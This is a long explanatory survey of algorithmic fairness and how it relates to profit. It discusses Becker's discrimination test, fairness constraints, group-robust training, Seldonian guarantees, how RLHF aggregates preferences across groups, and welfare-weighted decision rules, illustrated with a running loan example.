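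Looking at approval rates as well as averages does not always solve the problem. Simoiu and her co-authors constructed two situations in which officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband less often in the first, with identical figures in both situations. Officers need less suspicion to search the first group in one situation, and less to search the second group in the other. The figures can still match because officers in the second situation can more easily tell guilty from innocent drivers in one group than in the other.

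In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) found a condition that rules out such cases. As the estimated chance of repayment rises, group B's share of the applicants with that chance must either keep rising or keep falling. This tends to hold when lenders can judge people in each group about equally well. When the condition holds and a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate among its borrowers, the lender must be holding that group to a higher standard. The condition held approximately in data on online lending, law students, criminal defendants and police searches. However, the test can miss discrimination, including that of the prejudiced lender in the table, whose borrowers from B repay slightly less often than those from A.

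The problem can be less serious when lenders charge riskier borrowers more interest. If these lenders compete and are indifferent to risk, they should price every loan to earn the same expected return, so the average loan will be as profitable as the marginal one. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applied this version of the test to about 80,000 loans from an American online platform. The test is harder to interpret if a lender wants an extra return for taking risks, because loans to a riskier group would then be more profitable even without prejudice.

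Finding the marginal person is hard when a human makes the decision, and finding him may not be enough. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2024), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that the test can be invalid if decisions depend on more than the outcome it measures. For example, a bank might accept a risky borrower because he is likely to open a savings account. If group A has more such borrowers, marginal loans to A will earn less, and the bank will appear prejudiced against B even though it accepted them only to gain savings accounts.

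### Algorithms that auditors can inspect

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who rejects a candidate may hide his reasons or not know them. The builders of an algorithm have to choose what it predicts, which past cases it learns from and what information it uses, and an investigator can examine each choice. She can also change one detail of an application and see how the score changes. All this depends on the law requiring firms to keep records and hand them over.

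Becker's test also becomes easier. An auditor with the scores and the threshold can check how much the bank earned from borrowers just above it. She can also check whether people with a score of 95% repay 95% of the time in each group.

When people make the decisions, pursuing the stated goal more competently may reduce group differences. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, studied 2.2 million police stops in New York from 2008 to 2011. They estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon, then compared people with the same chance. Officers were about 15 percentage points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians than equally risky white ones. They frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. By concentrating on high-risk people, officers could have found almost as many weapons while frisking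 far fewer people, especially minorities. The police were not seeking profit, but as in Becker's argument, ignoring the stated goal led to worse results, and minorities were harmed more.

### The equity-minded planner

Some gaps between groups will remain even after a firm has removed prejudice. Rambachan and colleagues imagine a planner, an official who values good results overall but also wants disadvantaged groups to get more of the loans or jobs. Computer scientists often restrict the model such a planner can use, for example by excluding certain features. Rambachan and colleagues conclude that she should want the most accurate prediction available, just as a profit-seeking bank would, and should pursue equity through the rule for turning predictions into decisions.

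They reason that a prediction only summarises information. In the original loan example, group B had 30 applicants with a 95% chance of repaying and 70 with an 85% chance. Suppose the planner wants 60 loans to go to group B. With an accurate score, she lends to all 30 strong applicants and 30 weaker ones. The lender breaks even on these loans, giving up the 150 it would have earned by lending only to the strong applicants, and about 6 borrowers default. Without a score that distinguishes between B's applicants, she would have to choose at random. About 18 loans would go to strong applicants, leaving about 12 of them without one, and 42 would go to weaker applicants. The lender would lose 120, and about 7 borrowers would default.

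The same logic supports letting the model use race if that makes it more accurate. In a 2018 study of simulated college admissions, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan found that a model that used race could admit as many Black students as one that ignored it, while choosing students who went on to get better grades.

American law is often an obstacle to this, because using race in a decision can count as disparate treatment, meaning different treatment because of a protected trait. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) discusses a case from New Haven, Connecticut. The city discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidates would have been promoted, and it feared a disparate impact claim. In 2009 the Supreme Court sided with the twenty firefighters, nineteen white and one Hispanic, who had passed the exam and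 lost their chance of promotion. A planner who lowered the standard for one group would risk a similar legal challenge.

She also rarely controls the algorithm. In a model that Rambachan and colleagues describe, private firms make the decisions and a regulator can only ban them from using certain features. If firms must disclose all their data and how they trained the model, the regulator's best policy is to let them use any feature that predicts the outcome. This result depends on full disclosure, which few companies would volunteer.

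### Weak competition and prejudiced customers

Becker's argument depends on firms losing something when they discriminate. He noticed that monopolies discriminated against Black people more often than other firms did. According to Essential Scholars (2023), this puzzled the economists Armen Alchian and Reuben Kessel, because prejudice costs a monopolist money too. They argued in 1962 that governments often limit a monopoly's profits, and a manager who cannot keep extra profit gives up little by indulging his prejudices. In Becker's view, minimum wages and equal-pay rules can have a similar effect. If group B's wage cannot fall below group A's, an employer saves nothing by hiring from B, and prejudice leaves B's members unemployed instead of underpaid.

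Some evidence suggests that competition reduces discrimination. Sandra Black and Elizabeth Brainerd reported in 2004 that the unexplained part of the pay gap between American men and women had narrowed faster in industries where imports had ended the dominance of a few firms than in industries that were already competitive. A profit-seeking algorithm might do the same where competition is weak, but only if the owners want the extra profit enough to overrule their managers.

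Prejudiced customers are a more serious difficulty. If car buyers avoid Black salesmen, those salesmen will sell fewer cars, and a model trained on sales will correctly predict this. A profit-seeking dealer would then hire fewer of them and gain an advantage over his competitors. Kevin Murphy, a Chicago economist writing in Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* (2015), explains that Becker expected this kind of discrimination to outlast the prejudice of business owners. The law can forbid firms to pass on their customers' prejudices, but it is then protecting the minority from the profit motive. In lending, Coots and colleagues write that American courts have rejected "market forces" as an excuse for unequal terms and accepted only differences in creditworthiness.

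### A biased target

Rambachan and colleagues divide a gap between two groups' average predictions into three parts: a real difference in the outcome, a difference in how accurately the records measure it, and a difference in the model's errors. Better data and a better target can reduce only the last two.

If managers rate group B's work too harshly and the firm trains its model on their ratings, the model will treat their prejudice as poor performance by B. Becker's test will also fail, because the people from B who only just got hired will seem no better than their counterparts from A, even if they are. Loan repayment is harder to distort in this way than a manager's opinion, so the argument is more convincing for banks than for many employers. Jung and colleagues also point out that the recommendations of language models that screen job candidates are not guaranteed to be valid estimates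 of productivity, so a firm that uses one may not be maximising profit.

Defenders reply that a bad target is at least visible and that a firm can replace it. This works if the firm chose the target for convenience, but not if the target measures exactly what the firm wants. Rambachan and colleagues raise this possibility about an American health algorithm that directed extra care by predicting patients' costs instead of their illness. Cost may have been a careless proxy for health, or it may have been what hospitals and insurers cared about, in which case they would have no commercial reason to change the target.

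### Accurate prediction in an unequal society

Becker recognised the importance of the real differences that a perfectly measured target would leave. He estimated that disadvantages from outside the labour market, above all worse schooling, might explain more than half of the shortfall in Black Americans' earnings. In 1960 Black men aged 25 to 64 averaged under 8 years of schooling and white men more than 10.5. An employer who hires strictly by productivity will reproduce much of that difference and still pass Becker's test, which is partly why Kasy thinks the test defines fairness as profit. Economists in Becker's tradition would rather deal with the cause. Becker himself favoured school vouchers and charter schools, which he thought would bring competition into education.

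Sometimes, though, employers' decisions help cause the differences between groups. Patty and Penn contrast Phelps's explanation of statistical discrimination, in which groups already differ, with Arrow's, in which they start out identical. In Arrow's version, employers believe few people in group B have trained for a job, so they rarely hire from it. People in B then see little point in paying for training, and the belief comes true. This can happen without prejudice, and an employer who started hiring from B at random would lose money.

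More accurate information about individuals could break this circle. If an employer can tell who has trained, a person in B has as much reason to train as anyone else. But a model learns from past employees, and if almost nobody from B has trained or got the job, it has little evidence for recognising the first person from B who does train. Some employer would have to hire people from B before the data justified it, and its competitors might profit from what it learned.

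## The case for keeping the commercial goal and adding fairness constraints

Many engineers would keep profit as the goal but add a limit on how differently a system may treat groups, rather than rely on profit alone to narrow the gaps between them. The firm then earns as much as it can within that limit, and an auditor can check whether the firm has complied.

### The constrained problem

For a decision rule *d*, let *P*(*d*) be the expected profit and *G*(*d*) the gap between the groups, measured in approval rates, error rates or some other way. The constrained problem is to

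maximise *P*(*d*) subject to *G*(*d*) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the largest gap allowed. The penalty form drops the limit and maximises *P*(*d*) − *λG*(*d*), where *λ* is the profit the firm will give up to narrow the gap by one unit. This is often easier to train, because the system has a single quantity to maximise, but it is hard to know in advance how large a gap a given *λ* will leave.

In the original loan example, the profit rule approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Demographic parity allows no gap between these approval rates (*ε* = 0). The lender can move towards parity by refusing a strong applicant from A, which gives up a profit of 5, or by approving a weak one from B, which loses 5. Closing the 30-point gap therefore costs 150 either way.

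| Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Profit from A | Profit from B | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 60 | 30 | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| Both groups at 30% | 30 | 30 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Both groups at 45% | 45 | 45 | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Both groups at 60% | 60 | 60 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Every equal rate from 30% to 60% earns 300, and any other equal rate earns less. At 60%, thirty more people in B get loans and nobody in A loses one. A rate of 30% satisfies the constraint equally well, but it is levelling down, because thirty strong applicants in A lose their loans and nobody in B gains.

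A small change in the cost of a default breaks the tie. If a default cost the lender 88 instead of 90, the most profitable equal rate would be 60%, and the lender would make 120 loans. If a default cost 92, the most profitable equal rate would be 30%, and the lender would make only 60 loans.

The wording of the limit matters too. Under the 80 percent rule, group B's approval rate must be at least four-fifths of group A's. The lender could comply by raising B to 48 loans, at a cost of 90, or by cutting A to 37.5 loans, at a cost of 112.5. It would raise B, because each loan cut from A would lower the number required for B by only 0.8.

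In the penalty form, a penalty below 5 per percentage point would not change the gap, and one above 5 would close it completely. A real lender's gap would narrow more gradually as the penalty rose, because its applicants have many different chances of repaying.

### Data, training and thresholds

A firm can intervene in the data, in the training of the model, or in the threshold that turns scores into decisions.

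Reweighing, a simple way to change the data, gives each past case a weight so that group membership and repayment are no longer linked. Suppose the lender's records look like its current applicants, with 91 repayers in group A and 88 in B. Each defaulter from A would count as 1.17 people and each defaulter from B as 0.875, with much smaller changes for repayers. Both groups would then have a repayment rate of 89.5%. But a model trained on these records without group membership would estimate a repayment chance of about 94.6% for strong applicants and 85.3% for weak ones. The break-even point is 90%, so the lender would approve the same people as before.

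Engineers can change what a model learns by intervening in its training. They can add a penalty for unfairness to the error that the model minimises. They can also train a second model, called an adversary, to guess people's group from the first model's output, and reward the first model for making that guess harder.

The lender can change the approval threshold without changing the model. To approve 60 people in each group, it keeps the threshold for A, lowers the threshold for B to 85% and selects at random from B's weak applicants. This takes little work and is easy to understand, but the lender must know each applicant's group and could face a claim of disparate treatment.

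*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves that, for yes-or-no decisions, the best trade-offs between the decision-maker's gain and fairness always use a threshold for each group, wherever engineers intervene. The proof covers every possible decision rule and a wide range of fairness measures based on how much each group benefits on average. This gives a reason to doubt that it is safer to intervene earlier and leave group membership out of the decision.

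They also examined an existing training method on American census data, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The method had no access to the protected trait. When it reduced the gap in favourable decisions between the two groups to 5 percentage points, it still applied a lower threshold to one of them, presumably because other features indicated group membership. This is a single example, but it raises the legal question of whether a hidden double threshold should be more acceptable than an open one.

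Some fairness measures can even lead to a rule that favours people with a worse chance of success. Wilms and Heitz give an example that could describe a medical treatment. If a sick person is treated, the patient and the decision-maker each gain 1. If a healthy person is treated, the patient loses 1 and the decision-maker loses 0.5. When the rule must bring the groups' average benefits close together, the best rule treats people in one group only if their chance of being sick is *below* a threshold.

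This happens because it lowers that group's average benefit with relatively little loss to the decision-maker. When a patient who is certain to be sick is refused, the decision-maker loses 1 and the group's total benefit falls by 1. When the patient has a 60% chance of being sick, the decision-maker loses 0.4 but the total falls by only 0.2, which is twice the loss for each unit of benefit removed. Few people would call the result fair. A limit on approval rates alone never produces such a rule, although it can still lead a lender to refuse strong applicants.

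### Protecting the worst-served group

A maximin objective makes the result for the worst-served group as good as possible. It is associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society should arrange inequalities to benefit its worst-off members. If the lender maximised the lower of its two approval rates while still earning at least 300, it would approve 60% of each group. Cutting A's loans to 30 would not help, because the lower rate would still be 30%.

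Machine learning researchers usually apply the idea to errors. Standard training minimises the average error, whereas group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that group DRO often fails in large neural networks unless engineers also limit how closely the network fits its training data.

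One of their tasks was to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond or dark hair. Blond men made up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures, so a network could do well on average by associating blond hair with women. The table gives accuracy on new pictures. "Restrained" means the researchers added a strong penalty on large internal weights, which stops the network from memorising its training pictures.

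| What the training minimised | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst group's error | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Average error, restrained | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Worst group's error, restrained | 93.5% | 86.7% |

An unrestrained network can memorise every training picture, which brings its training error almost to zero for every group and leaves no worst group to improve. Once the researchers prevented memorisation, the network had to make some errors, and the objective strongly affected which ones. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose by more than 45 points, while average accuracy fell by about one.

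Group DRO requires a group label for each training example, though not for the people the system later judges. Many companies do not have these labels. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, developed a version that needs only an assumed minimum size for the smallest group. It ignores examples whose error is below a cut-off and minimises the average squared excess of the rest. If the model performs badly for a group, many of the group's members will be above the cut-off, so training concentrates on them without needing group labels. The researchers proved that the average error of any group of at least the assumed size cannot exceed a related quantity, which the method keeps low.

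People who get poor service may leave, which removes their data from the next round of training and makes the service worse for those who stay. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, chance differences were enough to start this process. After 500 rounds of standard training, one group had almost disappeared. The alternative method kept both groups, and accuracy for the smaller one was about 80%.

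For a more realistic test, Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They paid 1,000 online workers to retype tweets in one dialect or the other and say whether they would keep using the system, then used the answers to simulate how the number of users would change. For African-American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

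These results suggest that a company may sometimes protect a minority by taking a longer view of its profits, since customers who leave stop paying. The argument is weaker for a lender, which loses little when an applicant it considers unprofitable goes elsewhere. Hashimoto and colleagues considered their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions. The people for whom a model makes the largest errors may not belong to a group that has suffered discrimination, and some may just have faulty records.

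Sharma, Virdi and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Profit Maximization using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine the maximin idea with an explicit profit goal. A company has a fixed budget to pay some members of a social network to promote a product, and these members may spread the message to others. Each person costs a certain amount to pay and has a certain value to the company if the message reaches them. The company maximises the total value of the people reached minus the cost of the payments, on condition that every community provides at least a fraction *τ* of the value it could provide.

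The system learns by trial and error, choosing one person at a time. On three networks it usually earned more than six simpler methods, sometimes about ten times as much. In two of the six comparisons, however, it did much worse than the best of them at the smallest budget. The evidence for the guaranteed minimum is weaker. In training, Sharma and colleagues replaced it with the penalty form, adding the worst-served community's fraction to profit with a weight of 1. That fraction cannot exceed 1, while reported profits on one network ranged from about 55,000 to 260,000. Unless the researchers rescaled the figures, the fairness term could hardly have influenced the system. They reported profits, numbers of people paid and running times, but not what any community received. The minimum also measures value to the seller, so a community could meet it by buying things that do its members little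 good.

### Models that must pass a fairness test

A limit that a model meets on its training data may not hold for new people. In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that check this before they return a model. They called them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a measure *g* that is above zero when the model behaves unacceptably, and a tolerated failure rate *δ*. The algorithm must satisfy

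Pr(*g*(model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

The algorithm divides the data in two. It uses one part to find a profitable or accurate model that seems likely to pass, and the other to calculate a cautious upper estimate of *g* for that model. If the estimate is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Suppose a lender allows a gap of 5 points in approval rates and tolerates a 5% failure rate. In the test data, its model approves 52% of group A and 50% of group B. With 500 applicants from each group, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 8 points, so the model fails. With 5,000 from each, the upper estimate is about 4 points, so the model passes. Guarantees are therefore hardest to provide for small groups, because the firm has the least data about them.

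Thomas and colleagues tested the approach by predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their scores on nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between men's and women's average prediction errors within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%. In a second test, the researchers imposed five definitions of fairness in turn. Two existing fairness methods each violated at least one, while the Seldonian algorithms reliably satisfied all five without a large loss of accuracy.

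The original method certifies one model for one task. Companies now often build many products on the same representation, a numerical summary of a text, image or customer record that other models use as input. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to every yes-or-no prediction that anyone might later make from such a representation. The method trains an adversary to produce the largest group gap it can, and releases the representation only if the upper estimate of that gap is within the limit.

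On three datasets, their method stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time, as intended, and returned a representation at least 90% of the time. Six earlier methods either broke the limit more often or led to less accurate predictions. But the researchers ran each setting only 20 times, which only roughly tests a 90% guarantee, and on one dataset they allowed gaps of 16 to 48 percentage points. The guarantee also assumes the best possible adversary and that future people resemble those in the data, so a recession that hit one group harder could invalidate it.

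A Seldonian algorithm is also of limited use to a company that buys a finished model. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that such an algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate one that somebody else has already trained.

### Whose preferences shape a language model

Developers of language models face a similar choice between the average and the worst-served group. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Developers usually model the probability that someone prefers answer *x* to answer *y* as 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))), where *r* is the score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. These scores are a plausible proxy for what keeps a company's customers.

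If 80% of raters prefer *x* and 20% prefer *y*, a single reward model gives *x* the higher score, and training pushes the language model towards *x* for everyone. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes how a group's influence depends on how often its preferences appear in the data. In a controlled experiment, learning separate rewards for different kinds of preference narrowed the gaps between groups and made the model follow their preferences more accurately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that raters are often contractors who do not represent the public, so pooling their answers amounts to a voting rule that nobody explicitly chose.

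Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the maximin objective to this problem. They proved that a single reward model cannot adequately represent sufficiently diverse preferences. Their method sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group scores lowest. It worked in experiments with GPT-2 and a seven-billion-parameter model.

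Suppose one style of answer is worth 10 to each of 80 users and 2 to each of the other 20, while another style is worth 7 and 6. The first has the higher average, 8.4 against 6.8. The second is better under a maximin objective, although choosing it means that 80 people each lose 3 so that 20 can each gain 4. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the choice between these objectives to the dispute between the economist John Harsanyi, who favoured maximising average welfare, and Rawls.

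A developer could also take a weighted average of the groups' scores, which allows compromises between these positions. *MPO* (2025) shows that this method becomes maximin if an opponent chooses the weights to make the outcome as bad as possible. It also finds both methods impractical in some respects and proposes mixing the groups' preferences after training instead.

Other researchers put the constraint in the reward model. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) requires the model's scores to satisfy a fairness condition, such as demographic parity, while still ranking answers correctly and reflecting how strongly people prefer them. On standard tests with several language models, this reduced demographic bias and harmful answers, while answer quality stayed the same or improved.

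Developers can also intervene earlier, when they decide whose opinions to collect. Collecting comparisons from people is expensive, so companies often have an AI system supply some of them. The method in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses human comparisons for preferences that the AI predicts poorly or that the designers have chosen to give more weight. Correcting the AI's remaining guesses before training made little difference to the average result but improved results for the people served worst.

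Personalisation might avoid some of these compromises. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that estimate each user's preferences from a handful of comparisons by treating those preferences as a mixture of a few common patterns. A company can then give different users different answers, which works for style but not for a decision that everyone has to share, such as a lending rule.

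All these methods aim to satisfy people's preferences. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should first set a minimum standard that no preference can override, and accept that this rules out a great many preferences people have. This objection is especially serious for maximin, because a small group that wanted abusive answers could be the worst-served group and so determine what the model learned.

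One way to enforce such a standard is a Seldonian test, which a model must pass on held-back data before it is released. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to language models. The method trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. In experiments with three small language models, it produced safe models with high probability, and could make them both more helpful and less harmful than earlier methods did. The experiments tested harmlessness, not equal treatment, but a developer could use the same procedure to limit a gap between groups.

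## The case for replacing profit with people's welfare as the goal

A fairness constraint limits how a firm may pursue profit, but profit remains the goal. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) object that the most common fairness measures take the goal of the system's owner for granted. They would instead judge a system by how it affects people's lives.

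### The owner's goal as the standard of fairness

Kasy explains the problem with two invented cases. In one, a company uses an algorithm to promote the employees it expects to add most to profit. The company promotes Emily and Greg, who are white, and passes over Lakisha and Jamal, who are Black. An audit finds that the algorithm rated Lakisha as more likely to have children and Jamal as more likely to look after elderly relatives, either of which might keep them from working outside regular hours. An economist concludes that the system does not discriminate, because it is maximising profit as intended.

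In the other case, a university admits students by their predicted grades, with a lower cut-off for minorities who have long had few places there. The university rejects John, a white applicant, and he complains. An auditor calls the algorithm biased because it treats applicants with the same predicted grades differently.

Kasy traces both verdicts, that Emily's promotion is fair and that John's rejection is unfair, to the assumption that a decision is unfair only if it treats people of equal merit unequally. Merit here means how much a person contributes to what the decision-maker wants.

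Under this assumption, a profit-maximising employer in his model can count as fair however few people it hires from one of the groups. If it can tell perfectly which candidates are worth the wage, it hires all of them and nobody else, which satisfies predictive parity. By this measure, Kasy and Abebe conclude, an employer can be unfair only if it gives up profit to indulge a prejudice, measures productivity wrongly or predicts it imperfectly.

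If the lender in the loan example could foresee exactly who would repay, it would approve 91 people in group A and 88 in group B. If low wages meant that only 50 people in B could repay, the lender would approve 91 people in A and 50 in B, and would still satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates.

Kasy also proves a version for nearly perfect predictions. If two groups both have error rates below 2%, those rates must differ by less than 2 percentage points, so a firm that makes very few mistakes comes close to satisfying both measures. He concludes that the conflict between the two measures disappears as profit approaches the maximum possible with perfect foresight.

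Real lenders are far from having perfect foresight. With it, the lender would earn 1,790 instead of 450. Equal error rates would rule out its gap of 63% against 32% among eventual repayers, even though closing that gap would cost it money. Where prediction is poor, then, this measure requires more than the lender's own interest does.

Kasy exempts demographic parity from his criticism because it does not depend on merit, but he still thinks it is inadequate. If one group starts out poorer and a loan helps everyone by the same amount, equal approval rates leave that group just as far behind.

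### Inequalities that fairness measures miss

Kasy and Abebe find three faults in fairness measures based on merit. For each fault, they construct a case in which decisions become fairer, as measured by predictive parity, while people's lives become more unequal.

Fairness measures such as predictive parity accept any inequality that merit explains, whatever caused the difference in merit. To put figures on the paper's example, suppose 80% of one group and 70% of another would do a job well, and an employer who cannot tell candidates apart finds it profitable to hire them all. This violates predictive parity because the workers hired from the first group are more likely to do the job well. A perfect test would achieve parity by letting the employer hire only good workers, but 20% of the first group and 30% of the second would lose their jobs. This comparison counts only the workers' welfare,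 not the employer's gain.

The measures also ignore advantages that people have before the decision. Kasy and Abebe imagine an employer who receives a subsidy for hiring from a disadvantaged group. Half of each group is productive. Members of the disadvantaged group start with 0, everyone else starts with 1, and a job adds 1. With the subsidy, the employer hires the whole disadvantaged group but only the productive half of the other, so nobody ends up with less than 1. Removing the subsidy restores predictive parity but leaves the unproductive half of the disadvantaged group with 0.

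Finally, equality between groups can come with greater inequality within them. Suppose an employer's workers from one group have productivities of 1, 2 and 3, an average of 2, while those from another have productivities of 1 and 2, an average of 1.5. If the law requires equal averages, the employer can comply by no longer employing the second group's workers with a productivity of 1. This is levelling down again, because those workers lose their jobs and nobody gains one.

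Kasy and Abebe made the same comparison using the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute. They estimated how long defendants would have spent in jail under the actual scores, under scores lowered by one point for Black defendants and raised by one for white defendants, and under perfect prediction. "High scorers" are defendants who scored above 4, and the last column gives the spread of jail time across the middle half of all defendants.

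| Scores | High scorers who reoffend (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Spread of jail time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 24 days |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 25 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 60 days |

The actual scores come closer to predictive parity than the adjusted ones, but the racial gap in jail time is twice as wide under the actual scores. Perfect prediction would achieve parity but leave that gap almost unchanged, and it would more than double the spread in jail time among defendants in general. These estimates assume that the recorded facts about defendants, such as age and past offences, account for everything that influenced both their scores and their time in jail. In *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, a set of slides on the same work, Abebe and Kasy (2021) call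 this assumption "Not credible, but useful for illustration".

### Judging a system by its effects

The alternative begins with the causal effect of the loan or the job on each person's welfare, which is the difference between how they would fare with it and without it. A researcher who can estimate this effect for each kind of person can work out how any decision rule would distribute welfare.

Ranking those distributions requires a social welfare function, a rule that adds up how well off people are. Someone has to decide whose welfare it includes, since a loan or a prison sentence also affects people other than the borrower or the defendant. They must also decide whether welfare means income, health, legal rights or the satisfaction of people's preferences.

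A person's welfare weight is how much a gain to them counts. Many welfare functions give more weight to people who have less. For instance, if the planner adds up the square roots of people's resources, a small gain to someone who has 4 counts two and a half times as much as the same gain to someone who has 25.

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that any system built to maximise an average, such as average accuracy, already gives everyone a weight of 1, even if its designers never chose any weights. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) warns that with equal weights, a 1% minority that wants the opposite of everyone else loses out entirely.

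A welfare approach would not automatically reverse the verdicts in Kasy's two cases. The employer would have to consider how much a promotion would improve Lakisha's life compared with Emily's, and which of them is worse off now. The university would have to weigh the harm to John of losing his place against the benefit to the student who gets it.

### The loan example with welfare as the goal

Suppose a loan to an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying is worth 8 to the borrower on average. It costs the lender 5. If a unit of the lender's money has a weight of 1 and the borrower's welfare has a weight of *ω*, the planner makes the loan whenever

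8*ω* > 5, that is, whenever *ω* > 0.625.

She also lends to every 95% applicant, because the lender profits from these loans and, by assumption, the borrower benefits too. The table shows what happens to the 110 weaker applicants, 40 in group A and 70 in group B, under different weights.

| Weights of the 85% applicants | Loans to A | Loans to B | Lender's profit | Gain to 85% borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
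| All below 0.625 | 60 | 30 | 450 | 0 |
| Only B's above 0.625 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 560 |
| All above 0.625 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 880 |
| All above 0.625, B's higher, no loss allowed | 80 | 100 | 0 | 720 |

Making all 110 loans costs 550, which turns the profit of 450 into a loss of 100. Even if the owners gave up their whole profit, somebody would still have to cover that 100. To leave the owners as well off as before, the government would have to pay them the full 550.

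The lender could try to recover the 100 from its strong borrowers by charging each of them a little over 1 more. In a competitive market this would probably fail, because a rival could lend only to strong applicants and charge them less. Competition would then drive out the generous lender, as it does the prejudiced lender in Becker's argument.

An economist might also ask why the planner redistributes through loans instead of giving people cash. The loan costs 5 and is worth 8 to the borrower, so it helps him more than 5 in cash would. If it were worth only 4 to him, a high enough weight would still justify it, but the cash would help him more. The case for using weights to justify unprofitable loans is therefore strongest when a loan is worth more to the borrower than it costs, or when nobody will give him the cash instead.

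The planner can still consider profit. Kasy accepts that a welfare function can include the decision-maker's gains, and Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) build a method around this idea in *First-See-Then-Design*. They calculate the lender's profit and the borrowers' welfare separately, then plot the best available combinations so that the people concerned can see the options before choosing one. In an example with German credit data, they allowed a different threshold for each group. A rule that did as much as possible for the worse-off group kept about 98% of the lender's maximum profit, while making the groups' welfare exactly equal kept less than 75%.

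Gupta and colleagues are less critical of the usual fairness measures than Kasy is. They regard these measures as special cases, appropriate under some assumptions about what people gain and lose, and object mainly to imposing a measure before examining those assumptions.

### Whose welfare a firm already counts

The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to infer how much weight a lender's decision gives a borrower. When a lender refuses an 85% applicant, it forgoes 8 of good to avoid a cost of 5. A planner would make the same choice if it gave that borrower a weight below 0.625. If the loan would be worth 20 to a very poor applicant, refusing it implies a weight below 0.25. So among the people refused under the profit rule, those whom a loan would help most have the lowest implied weights. Kasy and Abebe propose such weights as one measure of how much power different people have.

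The calculation only sets limits on how much the lender values the borrower. A profitable loan shows almost nothing about this, because even a lender who cared nothing for the borrower would make it.

Rankings contain more information than yes-or-no decisions. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) used a ranking to study PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid cash to poor households. The government introduced it in stages across 506 villages as part of a randomised trial, so researchers could estimate how much the programme helped different kinds of household. Björkegren and colleagues then searched for the welfare weights that best explained the programme's ranking of households.

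PROGRESA ranked indigenous households well above others, but these households gained so much more from the money that a planner who weighted all households equally would have ranked them at least as high. The implied weight on indigenous households was, if anything, slightly below that on others. Mexicans surveyed in 2023, however, favoured giving indigenous households extra weight, according to VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), an account by the same researchers.

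A similar audit of a bank would be harder. The auditor would need good estimates of how loans affect different borrowers, and would have to decide which of a borrower's traits should be allowed to affect the weights. The auditor also couldn't infer the bank's intentions from its implied weights, because a bank has implied weights even if it has never considered how its loans affect people.

### Repairing past wrongs

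The planner's sum leaves out history. If an applicant from A and an applicant from B are equally poor and would benefit equally, she has no reason to prefer either, even if earlier lenders refused credit to everyone in B. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) argue that an algorithm should help make up for such treatment. They accuse fairness researchers of "algorithmic idealism", the assumption that society already rewards merit and that only bias or bad statistics prevent algorithms from being fair.

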